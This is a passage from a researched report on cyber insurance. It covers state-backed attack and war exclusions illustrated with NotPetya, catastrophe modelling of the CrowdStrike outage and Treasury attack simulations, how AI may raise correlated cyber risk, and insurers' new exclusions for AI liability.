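The insurer first has to show that a state carried out, directed or controlled the attack. The clause lets both sides consider a statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are located. For the Kyiv office that is Ukraine, whose security service publicly blamed its Russian counterparts on July 1, 2017, within days of the attack. The company could object that Ukraine was in conflict with Russia and had a motive to blame it. For the New Jersey computers it is the United States, which did not blame Russia until February 2018, more than seven months after the attack. Until then, the insurer would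 have had to rely on Ukraine's statement and whatever technical evidence its consultants could find. If the insurer cannot show that a state was responsible, the attack counts as a crime and the policy pays for both offices. The insurer might still argue that the losses arose "indirectly" from the fighting in eastern Ukraine, since the clause excludes indirect losses from war. A court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably reject this argument because the clause deals with cyber attacks separately.

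If Russia was responsible, the next issue is whether the attack was part of a war. The clause defines war as armed conflict involving physical force, which describes the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The White House statement that helps the insurer prove attribution also helps it connect the attack to that fighting, because the statement described NotPetya as part of an effort to destabilize Ukraine. The company would answer that sabotaging accounting software had little to do with the fighting. If the insurer wins this argument, the company gets nothing, even for its losses in New Jersey, because the exception for computers elsewhere applies only to attacks that are not part of a war.

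If the attack was not part of a war, the outcome depends on what it did to Ukraine. NotPetya disrupted essential services by hitting Ukrainian banks, hospitals and power companies, but a court would have to decide whether the impact on the country's functioning was "major". If the impact was major, Ukraine is an impacted state, and the company loses its cover for Kyiv but keeps it for New Jersey. Under LMA5566A it would lose cover for both. If Ukraine was not an impacted state, the policy pays in full.

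The middle outcome would be awkward to apply, because the clause excludes only "that part" of a loss that arises from the excluded attack. The company and its insurer would have to divide the cost of one worldwide shutdown between computers in two countries. Cloud computing makes this harder, because the location of a service provider's servers also counts. A New Jersey firm with no office in Ukraine could lose cover for data its provider stored there.

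The courts in Merck's case could rule without deciding who was responsible for the attack or examining the conflict in Ukraine, but under the new wording they would have to do both. The new exclusion is much clearer than the old one about whether it applies to cyber attacks, but it requires courts to make findings about international affairs that judges are poorly placed to make.

### Infrastructure exclusions

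An insurer can avoid some of these problems by excluding losses caused by the failure of infrastructure outside the policyholder's control, typically the power grid, telecommunications or the core of the internet. The exclusion usually applies whatever caused the failure, so nobody has to identify an attacker.

As an alternative to the "significant impairment" test, Lloyd's accepts an infrastructure exclusion combined with an exclusion for cyber attacks that a state answers with force. *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), the LMA's list of wordings it has assessed, includes such combinations from the insurer AXA XL and the brokers Marsh and WTW.

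An infrastructure exclusion is a more direct way to limit accumulation risk, because a grid failure can interrupt thousands of policyholders at once, whether a foreign army or a software error causes it. But because the exclusion applies whatever the cause, it also removes cover for accidents unrelated to war. And it would have done little to limit claims from NotPetya, such as Merck's, which arose from damage to companies' own computers rather than from a power cut.

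### The objections and Lloyd's reply

Attributing an attack to a state can take longer than a company whose computers have stopped working can wait. Simmons & Simmons note that policyholders need a decision urgently while insurers need time to investigate, and suggest that insurers may pay for the initial emergency response but reserve the right to refuse the rest of the claim. A government may also decline to name the attacker, to avoid a confrontation or to protect its sources. The insurer bears the burden of proof, which helps the policyholder in court because an insurer without access to classified intelligence may struggle to meet it. It helps much less in the first few weeks, because the insurer can withhold payment in the meantime.

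Large companies usually buy cover in layers from several insurers, and Araullo says some Marsh clients have five or more different war exclusions across those layers. One insurer might have to pay for an attack that the insurer above it can refuse to cover.

The broader objection is that these clauses take cover away when customers most need it. Jon Bateman, in a 2020 report for the Carnegie Endowment, accepted that insurers have to protect their solvency, but argued that the public also has an interest in adequate cover, with government support if necessary. He thought litigation was unavoidable but careful drafting could reduce its effects. As one option, he proposed two complementary exclusions, one for uninsurable catastrophes and one for war or other state-sponsored attacks.

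Lloyd's replies that insurers have to keep their exposure within what they can measure and survive. In a 2024 bulletin, Y5433, its chief underwriting officer conceded that some state-backed attacks pose no systemic risk and that some systemic risks do not come from states. But *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) explains that a state may attack to disrupt another country, and so may design the attack to cause widespread failures. An insurer that fails after such an attack also cannot pay customers hit by ordinary ransomware attacks that year.

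Swiss Re went further in September 2026, arguing that "extreme cyber accumulation" exceeds what private capital can carry (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital*). This supports Lloyd's in principle, but Swiss Re treats the conclusion as true by definition. Its study classified the risks that 91 large American companies disclose to investors, and those disclosures cannot show how large a cyber loss insurers could survive.

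The reply is a good argument for limiting catastrophic losses, but a weaker one for the limit Lloyd's chose. The "significant impairment" test measures harm to a country, whereas an insurer's survival depends on its total claims. An attack could paralyze the hospitals of a small state where few firms buy cyber insurance, and cost Lloyd's almost nothing. Another could wipe computers at thousands of insured companies in fifty countries without seriously impairing any one country. Insurers using LMA5566 or LMA5567 would have to pay all the resulting claims, unless the attack was part of a war. Bateman's separation of catastrophe from war addresses insurers' problem more directly.

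### How the clauses have spread and changed

LMA5567A quickly became the most popular of the LMA's revised clauses, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023). Many companies have also written their own clauses. The LMA's list includes wordings from AIG, Beazley, Chubb and Zurich, and most of those listed follow LMA5567 in covering computers outside the impacted state. Zurich, which fought Mondelez over the old wording, has five versions on the list. Several insurers and brokers have softened the test so that an attack harming only the policyholder cannot trigger the exclusion, however important the policyholder is to its country.

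Adoption is much patchier outside Lloyd's, and some syndicates complained that Y5381 put them at a disadvantage against competitors who did not have to follow it, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024).

Lloyd's nevertheless tightened its rules. Some wordings, including one from Marsh, had covered wartime cyber attacks on computers outside the warring countries. They would have protected the New Jersey office in the example even if NotPetya was part of a war. Since January 2025 Lloyd's has banned these wordings for insurance and reinsurance. A syndicate that wants to cover such attacks must now grant that cover explicitly, for example through a separate product. Managing agents report to Lloyd's twice a year on which kinds of exclusion they use.

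In April 2026 the Lloyd's insurer Canopius began selling separate cover for state-backed attacks, including those that are part of a physical conflict (Canopius, 2026). The broker Miller placed the first policy in June (Intelligent Insurer, *Miller places first affirmative cyber war policy*). In July a Lloyd's syndicate run by Antares backed a similar product for American power, water and gas companies, which caps both the payout to each client and the total payout to all clients (Recamara, 2026, *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*).

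The overall maximum limits accumulation risk without an exclusion, because it caps the insurers' total loss however many clients one attack hits. But clients share that fixed sum, so the cover may run out in the kind of attack it is meant for. These products suggest that private insurers can sell some cyber war cover, but they do not show that insurers could provide it to the whole economy.

There appears to be no public record of an insurer refusing a claim under one of the new exclusions. Insurers may have done so privately, since many coverage disputes end in arbitration or a confidential settlement. The attack on Stryker in March 2026 looked like a possible test of the exclusions, but the company does not seem to have had a cyber policy, according to Repko of the law firm Haynes Boone in *Healthcare Info Security* (2026).

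## The CrowdStrike outage and the estimates of a cyber catastrophe

An exclusion for state-backed attacks does not limit losses from an accident. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, thought the outage might cause the largest loss ever on policies written specifically for cyber. (NotPetya cost more, but victims such as Merck and Mondelez claimed on property insurance.) But CyberCube expected the insured loss from the outage to be no more than about a tenth of that year's cyber premiums. Insurers and governments have to rely on models to estimate how much worse an event could be, and their estimates differ from one model to another.

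### What failed on July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack and receives frequent automatic updates about new threats. That morning's update supplied 21 input fields, but the program expected 20, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The mismatch made Falcon read memory outside its proper bounds, and Windows crashed.

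CrowdStrike issued a fix within about an hour, but many of the machines that had already crashed needed manual repair. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They were unusually important because CrowdStrike's customers included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Airlines canceled or delayed more than 7,000 flights, and the outage also disrupted hospitals, banks and shops, according to *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter.

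Nobody knows exactly what the CrowdStrike outage cost. Parametrix, an insurer that specializes in outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* attributes $1.94 billion of this to health care, $1.15 billion to finance and $0.86 billion to air travel. But the modeling firm Guidewire put the economic loss at $1 billion to $3 billion, and a historical dataset used in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) gives $1.7 billion. Since estimates of an event that has already happened differ by a factor of three, estimates of hypothetical ones should have wide margins of error.

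### Why insurers paid so little

CyberCube estimated insured losses from the outage at $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion. Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) reports that Parametrix expected insurers to pay $540 million to $1.08 billion for the Fortune 500 alone. That is 10% to 20% of the losses Parametrix estimated for those companies.

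Much of the gap comes from waiting periods. Cyber policies usually pay for lost income only if systems stay down for a minimum time, which Guy Carpenter puts at 4 to 12 hours and Dyson at 8 to 12. Many companies recovered before then. Others had policies that covered interruptions caused by an attack but not by a "system failure", or covered system failures only up to a low sublimit. The outage also involved no ransom, stolen data or corrupted files, so companies had little to claim for investigation, legal notices or data recovery. Guy Carpenter calculated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of the companies with cyber insurance.

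Policy limits reduced payments to the worst-hit companies. Large American corporations buy an average of about $120 million of cyber cover, and European ones about $90 million, according to Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026).

Waiting periods greatly reduce what insurers pay for short outages but barely reduce what they pay for long ones. Suppose a company loses $100,000 for every hour its systems are down, and its policy covers only losses after the first eight hours. A ten-hour outage costs the company $1 million, of which the insurer pays $200,000. A five-day outage costs $12 million, of which the insurer pays $11.2 million. The second outage is 12 times as long, but the insurer pays 56 times as much. Insurers therefore can't estimate their losses from a long outage by scaling up what they paid for a short one in proportion to its length.

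### The AWS outage and other near misses

On October 20, 2025, a fault in an automated system that manages internet addresses disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, for much of a day. The disruption began in one group of data centers in Northern Virginia but affected websites and apps around the world. CyberCube first estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. The range was wide partly because losses depended on how many customers were down for longer than their waiting periods.

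The US Treasury's insurance office counts both the CrowdStrike outage and recent cloud outages as near misses. These outages confirm that otherwise unrelated companies can fail together when they share a supplier, and insurers can use them to check which of their customers depend on the same one. But insurers can learn little from them about the worst case, because the supplier controlled the faulty system each time and was trying to repair it, whereas an attacker would try to stop the repair. Physical damage can also make recovery much slower. Lopez and Nkameni note that when a data center of the French cloud company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers lost their backups as well, because they were in the same building.

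Guy Carpenter estimated that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cause $600 million to $2 billion of insurable loss, only about twice its estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. It was more concerned about several medium-sized events in one year. It counted five such events between May 2023 and August 2024, including CrowdStrike and the ransomware attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare. If several fell within the term of one reinsurance contract, they could together cost more than 10% of the industry's premiums.

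### How a catastrophe model works

Catastrophe models, which insurers first used for hurricanes and earthquakes, simulate thousands of possible years. A cyber model starts with a catalog of events, such as the failure of a cloud provider, and an assumed frequency for each. It uses data on companies' software and suppliers to identify which policyholders an event would affect. For each one, it estimates how long systems would be down and how much recovery would cost, then applies the policy's deductible, waiting period and limit to calculate the insurer's payment. The sum of these payments is the insurer's loss for one simulated year.

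The mean loss over all the simulated years is the average annual loss, the premium an insurer would need to cover such events in the long run, before expenses and the cost of capital. Ranking the years by loss gives the loss at each return period. In 10,000 simulated years, the worst 100 reach the 1-in-100-year loss, and the worst ten reach the 1-in-1,000-year loss.

More simulations make these figures steadier, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about how often attacks succeed or how far they spread. Hurricane modelers can test their assumptions against long records of storms, but Henderson and colleagues had a dataset of only 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, and attackers' methods changed during that time. Models can also lack the kind of event that occurs. When CrowdStrike's update failed, some models contained only malicious attacks, so Guy Carpenter had to adapt similar scenarios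 from other models by changing the software affected, the number of users and the length of the outage.

### Treasury's three simulations

In June 2026 the Treasury published simulations of three cyber attacks in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The office wanted to know whether such attacks could trigger the federal terrorism backstop, so it assumed that terrorists carried them out. It built synthetic portfolios, which are smaller sets of policies with the same overall features as the real ones, from data that American insurers had reported for 2024. It then ran the three attacks, each on a different portfolio, over 10,000 simulations.

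In the first attack, terrorists break into a leading email service, encrypt the data of selected users and demand a ransom. In the second, they break into a certificate authority, a company whose digital certificates let computers verify one another, and revoke huge numbers of certificates. Browsers stop trusting thousands of websites, and employees can't log in remotely. The third attack is ransomware that spreads by itself through a newly discovered flaw in an operating system and reaches most of that system's users.

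| Attack | Insurers in the portfolio | Annual premium | Average annual loss | 1-in-20-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware through an email service | 23 small | $338 million | $20.5 million | $51.6 million | Over $1.7 billion |
| Mass revocation of certificates | 13 larger | $2.66 billion | $117.8 million | None | $13.9 billion |
| Self-spreading ransomware | 61 of all sizes | $4.17 billion | $238.9 million | None | $49.21 billion |

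The self-spreading ransomware causes no losses at the 50-year return period either. The loss is $3.29 billion at 100 years, less than one year's premium, and $49.21 billion at 1,000 years, nearly twelve years' premium. Lost income makes up about half of the total and ransom payments a fifth. The 1,000-year loss is less than 3% of the $1.84 trillion that the policies could in theory pay out.

Insurers can easily afford the average annual loss from this attack, which is only about 6% of premiums, but holding enough capital for an extreme loss is much more expensive. An insurer that held $45 billion on top of its premiums to survive the 1-in-1,000-year loss, and paid investors 5% a year for it, would need $2.25 billion annually, more than half of the portfolio's premiums. Real insurers can reduce this cost by using the same capital to back their other business, but the same money can't pay for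 both disasters if two happen together.

The Federal Insurance Office applied no exclusions or reinsurance in its estimate. Exclusions would reduce the total, although those for state-backed attacks might not apply to terrorists acting alone. Reinsurance would move part of the loss to other companies without reducing it. The office also had to estimate deductibles, sublimits and waiting periods from the modeling tool's database, and the hourly example above suggests how much waiting periods matter.

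Other omissions make the figures too low. The portfolios leave out foreign specialist insurers, which write about 22.5% of American cyber premiums. Each result also covers a single type of attack, so the chance of a loss that large from any cause is higher. Estimates of similar events can also differ widely. The third scenario's 1-in-1,000-year loss is about 25 times the top of Guy Carpenter's range for ransomware in an operating system. Guy Carpenter gave no return period, so it may have assumed a much milder attack.

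### The dispute over the tail

Because there have been so few very large events, Henderson and colleagues tried to infer their frequency from smaller ones. They used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated incidents and claims with a shared cause. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims, most of them costing less than $1 billion, which they call "kittens". They measured size by the number of insured victims, because claims data don't include losses below the deductible or above the limit.

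The event sizes were consistent with a power law in which an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Henderson and colleagues extrapolated this to an event 100 times the size of the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. They equated such an event with a loss of about $200 billion and expected one every 206 years on average. They concluded that cyber catastrophes should be insurable, because five natural disasters in the past twenty years have each cost over $100 billion.

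Their own result gives a reason for doubt. If events ten times as large are only 5.5 times as rare, they contribute about 1.8 times as much to the expected loss, and each further tenfold increase in size multiplies the contribution by 1.8 again. The expected loss then depends mainly on events larger than any that have happened. The fit corresponds to a tail index α of 0.74, and when α is below 1, spreading the risk can make an extreme loss more likely. Policy limits cap insurers' losses, but the limits add up to far more than insurers' capital.

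The tail may be lighter than the power law implies, because two other distributions, in which the largest events are much rarer, fitted the data about as well. Henderson and colleagues also point out that people react to an attack in progress, which a simple power law doesn't account for. During NotPetya, companies that heard the news switched off their computers before the malware could reach them.

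The figure of 206 years is very uncertain, because repeating the calculation on resampled data gave results with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging return periods also makes an event look too rare. If half of the calculations gave 50 years and half gave 450, the mean would be 250 years, but the average annual chance would be 1.1%, or once in 90 years. The method also predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit only about once every 28 years, whereas the historical dataset contains nine between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in that dataset date from 1998 to 2004, and that the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost.

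Lopez and Nkameni think that nobody can accurately estimate the probability of catastrophes that have not yet occurred, so in their model they assume that a cloud provider has failed. The European insurance regulator also recommends cloud failure as a scenario for stress tests. An insurer can use such a test to limit its exposure without knowing how likely a failure is. But it can't use the test to set a price, and neither could a government that wanted to charge for a backstop.

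Swiss Re holds that extreme accumulation is by definition more than private capital can bear. To assess this, suppose a cyber event caused $200 billion of economic damage and insurers paid the same 10% to 20% that Parametrix estimated for CrowdStrike. They would owe $20 billion to $40 billion, or between one and two and a half years of worldwide cyber premiums. That would be a severe loss for cyber insurers, but the wider industry has paid for larger disasters. A longer or malicious event would increase the insured share, and covering the full $200 billion would take about twelve years of premiums. Private insurers may well be able to survive the losses they cover today but unable to cover most of what the economy would lose.

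### The market and the protection gap

Swiss Re expects cyber insurance premiums to total $16.4 billion worldwide in 2026, with about two-thirds coming from North America. In the United States, cyber insurance accounts for less than 1% of property and casualty premiums, a category that includes car, home and business insurance.

Most businesses have no cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that 60% to 70% of large corporations and 40% to 50% of mid-sized companies buy it, but only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized firms and 5% to 10% of the very smallest. Companies that buy it can still be badly underinsured, and about ten losses a year substantially exceed the average limit that large companies purchase. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself, infected about 300,000 computers in 2017. The Federal Insurance Office cites estimates of $4 billion in economic losses and $60 million in insured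 losses, or 1.5%, though far fewer companies had cyber insurance then. Gorelick (2024) reported that the vast majority of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage would also be uninsured.

Insurers do not behave as if they fear ruin. Prices have fallen for four years in a row, according to Swiss Re's data. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* attributes the decline to abundant capacity and strong competition, and finds that the business is still broadly profitable and that price cuts are slowing. In July 2026 Dyson reported that American prices had been nearly flat in the first quarter while British prices were down 7% on average, and that insurers and brokers thought prices were still high enough.

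Falling prices are good evidence that insurers can handle routine losses, but much weaker evidence that they can handle rare, extreme ones, because competitors cut prices during a long run of good years whether or not the risk has changed. Exclusions may also have removed some of the worst losses from the policies whose prices are falling.

Catastrophe bonds are a better test, because their investors take on only tail losses. Beazley, AXIS, Swiss Re and Chubb sold the first cyber bonds for the wider institutional market in late 2023, raising about $415 million in total. The industry's loss-tracking service classed the CrowdStrike outage as a cyber catastrophe, but Artemis, a news service that covers this market, reported that it was not expected to trigger any of the bonds. Investors have shown that they will accept cyber risk at a price, but not yet that they will buy such bonds again after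 losing money on them.

The bonds are also small. The first four together would have covered less than 1% of Treasury's 1-in-1,000-year loss. The Geneva Association, a think tank funded by insurance companies, considers extreme cyber losses too large or uncertain for insurers and reinsurers to bear alone and wants more money from capital markets. It cites a study that found capital would have to grow fivefold to support even the more cautious forecasts of premium growth. Hinton reports that Swiss Re's study of interconnected risks recommends combining public money, reinsurance and securities such as these bonds.

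### How AI could change correlated attacks

An attacker who wants to hit thousands of companies at once needs a flaw in software they all use and a way to exploit it before they install a fix. AI models can now find such flaws and help turn them into working attacks. With these models, an attacker can search many widely used programs at the same time, and each program's maker has less time to respond. This would raise both the number of attacks and the correlation between policyholders' losses.

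In June 2026, the Federal Insurance Office listed AI tools among the possible causes of catastrophic cyber losses, citing a warning to insurers about systemic risk from Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos. Swiss Re's study also warned that AI's ability to find vulnerabilities could make attacks on critical infrastructure easier. It noted that three companies controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, so a flaw in one provider's systems could affect a large part of the economy. The title of an article by a CyberCube vice president, *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* (Ford, 2026), uses the insurance term "accumulation" for this concern, meaning losses on many policies from a single event.

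Others in the industry are calmer. *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) reports that Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, said the media tended to exaggerate the threat from Mythos and that defenders had the advantage. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, has issued increasingly urgent warnings about the model, but *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported that in October they had not yet affected the price of cyber insurance. Ford's company sells models of accumulation risk and Williamson's sells insurance, so each has a commercial reason for his view.

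Both could be right. Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, detect break-ins sooner and restore systems faster, which would reduce ordinary losses. The insurer in the earlier example pays $78 million in an ordinary year and $2.3 billion in a 1-in-100 bad year. If AI halves its losses in ordinary years but doubles the chance of a bad year to 2%, its average annual payout falls from $100 million to about $84 million. The insurer could cut its prices and report better results for many years, even though a catastrophe had become twice as likely.

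Faster repair also helps only if customers install the fix. When NotPetya struck, many companies had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released three months earlier. Automatic updates would solve this problem, and Guy Carpenter warns that delaying updates to security software leaves companies open to new attacks. But an automatic security update crashed 8.5 million machines in July 2024, and if AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it, software makers will have to release fixes faster and with less testing.

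## Exclusions for AI in business liability insurance

When a company's own AI systems harm people by mistake, the victims' claims usually fall under its liability insurance, which pays when a business is legally responsible for someone else's loss. Most liability policies don't mention AI. In January 2026 Verisk, an American firm that drafts standard policy wordings, began offering insurers three optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions.

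### What liability policies cover

A general liability policy pays when a company's premises, operations or products injure someone or damage their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. AI can cause any of these harms. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the modeling firm CyberCube, describes a defamation suit against Microsoft by someone whom Bing's AI-assisted results had confused with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name.

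Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), pays when bad professional work costs a client money. Accountants, lawyers and consultants buy it. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government in which an AI model had invented citations, experts and a legal quotation. A client that lost money by acting on such a report might sue for damages. Technology E&O is the equivalent for companies that sell software or technology services. A startup might buy it in case its AI bookkeeping agent pays customers' bills twice.

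Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's managers, for instance by shareholders who say the managers exaggerated what the company's AI could do.

Policies that don't mention AI may provide silent cover for it, as property policies did for NotPetya. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The insurer Allianz Commercial thinks confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because other losses go unnoticed in cyber, D&O and liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

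### Verisk's three exclusions and Berkley's broader one

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) supplies the standard forms behind more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. An insurer that uses these forms can attach an ISO exclusion or leave it off. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's own description of the three:

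| Exclusion | Cover it changes | Harm it excludes if generative AI was the source |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products a company has sold and work it has completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

Suppose a hardware store's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, which injures him, and tells another customer that a rival store sells stolen tools. If the store's policy includes CG 40 47, it covers neither claim. If it includes CG 40 48 instead, it covers the injury but not the defamation. If a warehouse robot's vision system misjudges a distance and the robot hits a visitor, the store is probably still covered with either exclusion, because the vision system doesn't generate content. None of the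 three exclusions changes professional liability, technology E&O or cyber policies.

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone the policy covers, and to developing AI, publishing content made with it, failing to detect other people's AI-generated content, and breaching any legal duty concerning AI. An executive sued by shareholders for overstating what the company's AI can do, or for saying too little about it, would have no cover.

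The word "alleged" matters because an American liability insurer usually has to pay for a defense whenever the complaint describes something the policy would cover, even if the allegations are false. Berkley's exclusion also covers allegations, so Berkley may be able to refuse the defense if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI played a part. But plaintiffs have a reason to leave AI out of their complaints, since an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay them.

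### Who has filed, and who has adopted

Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) lists Berkley, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax among the insurers that have filed for AI exclusions. Most filings use the ISO wording. The Information, a technology publication, reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was considering further exclusions for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text.

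Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO clauses at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, for the claim that many companies have already lost their cover. That claim therefore has little support, though it may turn out to be right as policies come up for renewal.

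### What RAND found in the filings

The most direct study of insurers' positions is *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, which the research institute RAND published in September 2026. They read policy forms that insurers had submitted to state regulators, along with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and those that have not declared a position, which is the largest group. One insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy.

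Romanosky and Robinson identified the insurers that exclude AI from the filings and classed the rest as silent. That method can't distinguish an insurer that has decided to pay AI claims from one that has never considered them. They also found no standalone AI policy in the filings, even though several companies sell one. These policies mostly come from specialist insurers, which can often sell without filing their wording, so the filings are poor evidence of what a company can buy, though they are good evidence of what standard policies exclude.

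RAND concludes that a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI-related losses, but that disputes are more likely. A customer whose claim fits the policy's ordinary terms may reasonably expect payment, but whether the insurer has to pay depends on wording that nobody wrote with AI in mind.

The study also shows that the existing record of lawsuits and incidents bears little resemblance to the risk insurers are trying to price. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 concern intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involve misinformation or deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. Ordinary companies that use AI in their work make up most of the customers for general and professional liability insurance, but Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*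 that they barely appear in these data.

### Mapping threats to policies

Leung and colleagues mapped the market in more detail in May 2026. They compared the 55 threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products and endorsements, six traditional kinds of policy, and six actual or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

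| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | – |

The majority for "expressly covered" is weak evidence of how well companies are insured. More than half of the items are products designed to cover AI, and a product counts as covering a threat if its marketing names that threat. Leung and colleagues therefore call their total an upper bound. The grid also gives a new product with few customers the same weight as a type of policy that most large companies own.

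A map by the broker Aon, adapted by the Geneva Association, compares 14 AI risks with eight standard kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But many of those gaps have nothing to do with AI. General liability insurance, for example, was never meant to cover patent claims or stolen money, for which companies buy specialist policies.

Berkley's D&O and E&O exclusion removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats in the grid. The researchers coded the Verisk clauses as removing cover for only three, but warn that a court could read the phrase "arising out of" as excluding many more. Eight products cover hallucination, in which a model invents false statements and presents them as fact. A companion study compared the threats with 3,054 real incidents and found that products are not aimed at the most common threats. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss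 of accuracy as conditions change, which caused none of the recorded incidents. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

### Too little loss history

Insurers have several reasons to pull back from covering AI, and exclusions address some of them better than others. The simplest is that insurers don't know what an average AI claim costs. CSIS lists losses from similar failures ranging from C$812, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a refund, to the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. That range overstates the difficulty, because no single kind of policy would cover both losses. An insurer that covers only accountants needs to know only what accountants' AI mistakes cost, though nobody has good data on that either.

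Insurers often can't tell how a customer uses AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, the Lloyd's Market Association found that most answers were opinions because insurers collected little information about customers' AI use. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan can reveal that a company uses the model Claude, but not whether Claude drafts its advertisements or approves its payments. A questionnaire helps only until the company changes its systems.

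Adverse selection is more likely because insurers can't tell which customers to charge more. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a serious incident were more interested in cover.

Time should ease this problem. Every insurance market starts without claims data, and insurers can begin with low limits while they collect some.

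### Unsettled liability law

An insurer with perfect data on AI failures still would not know who has to pay for them. Several companies are usually involved: the model's developer, a software firm that builds a product on the model, and the business that uses the product. Courts are only beginning to divide responsibility among them, as EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) explains. The European Union proposed common liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

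A Gallagher study found that AI-related lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. The first figure reflects a very low starting point, and Testudo, which supplied the data, sells insurance against such lawsuits. Still, when lawsuits more than double in a year, past claims are a poor guide to the next year's.

Legal uncertainty can also produce correlated losses without any technical failure. A single ruling can make a common practice unlawful for many companies at once, which RAND calls a "legal shock". Suppose 500 employers screen job applicants with similar software from different suppliers, and a court decides that this kind of screening discriminates against older people. All 500 may then face claims for decisions they made years earlier. An insurer would not be protected by having spread its coverage across employers that use different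 suppliers.

### When many policyholders depend on one model

Businesses that rely on the same few AI providers form what AXA XL's *Generative AI* calls "digital monocultures", which are more exposed to a catastrophe. CyberCube divides the possible events into six families. In September 2026 AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four scenarios of their own, but Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, notes that they did not say which policy would pay in each. CyberCube likewise left that part of its table blank for insurers to complete. Under common wordings, the answers would probably look like this:

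| CyberCube's event family | Nearest AXA XL scenario | Policies that might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information, such as copyright in training data | None | Media, technology E&O, D&O |
| Output failure: the model gives a person bad information | Defective output harms a third party | Professional liability, technology E&O, general liability |
| Automated decision failure: the system itself acts wrongly | Defective output harms a third party | Professional liability, technology E&O, employment practices |
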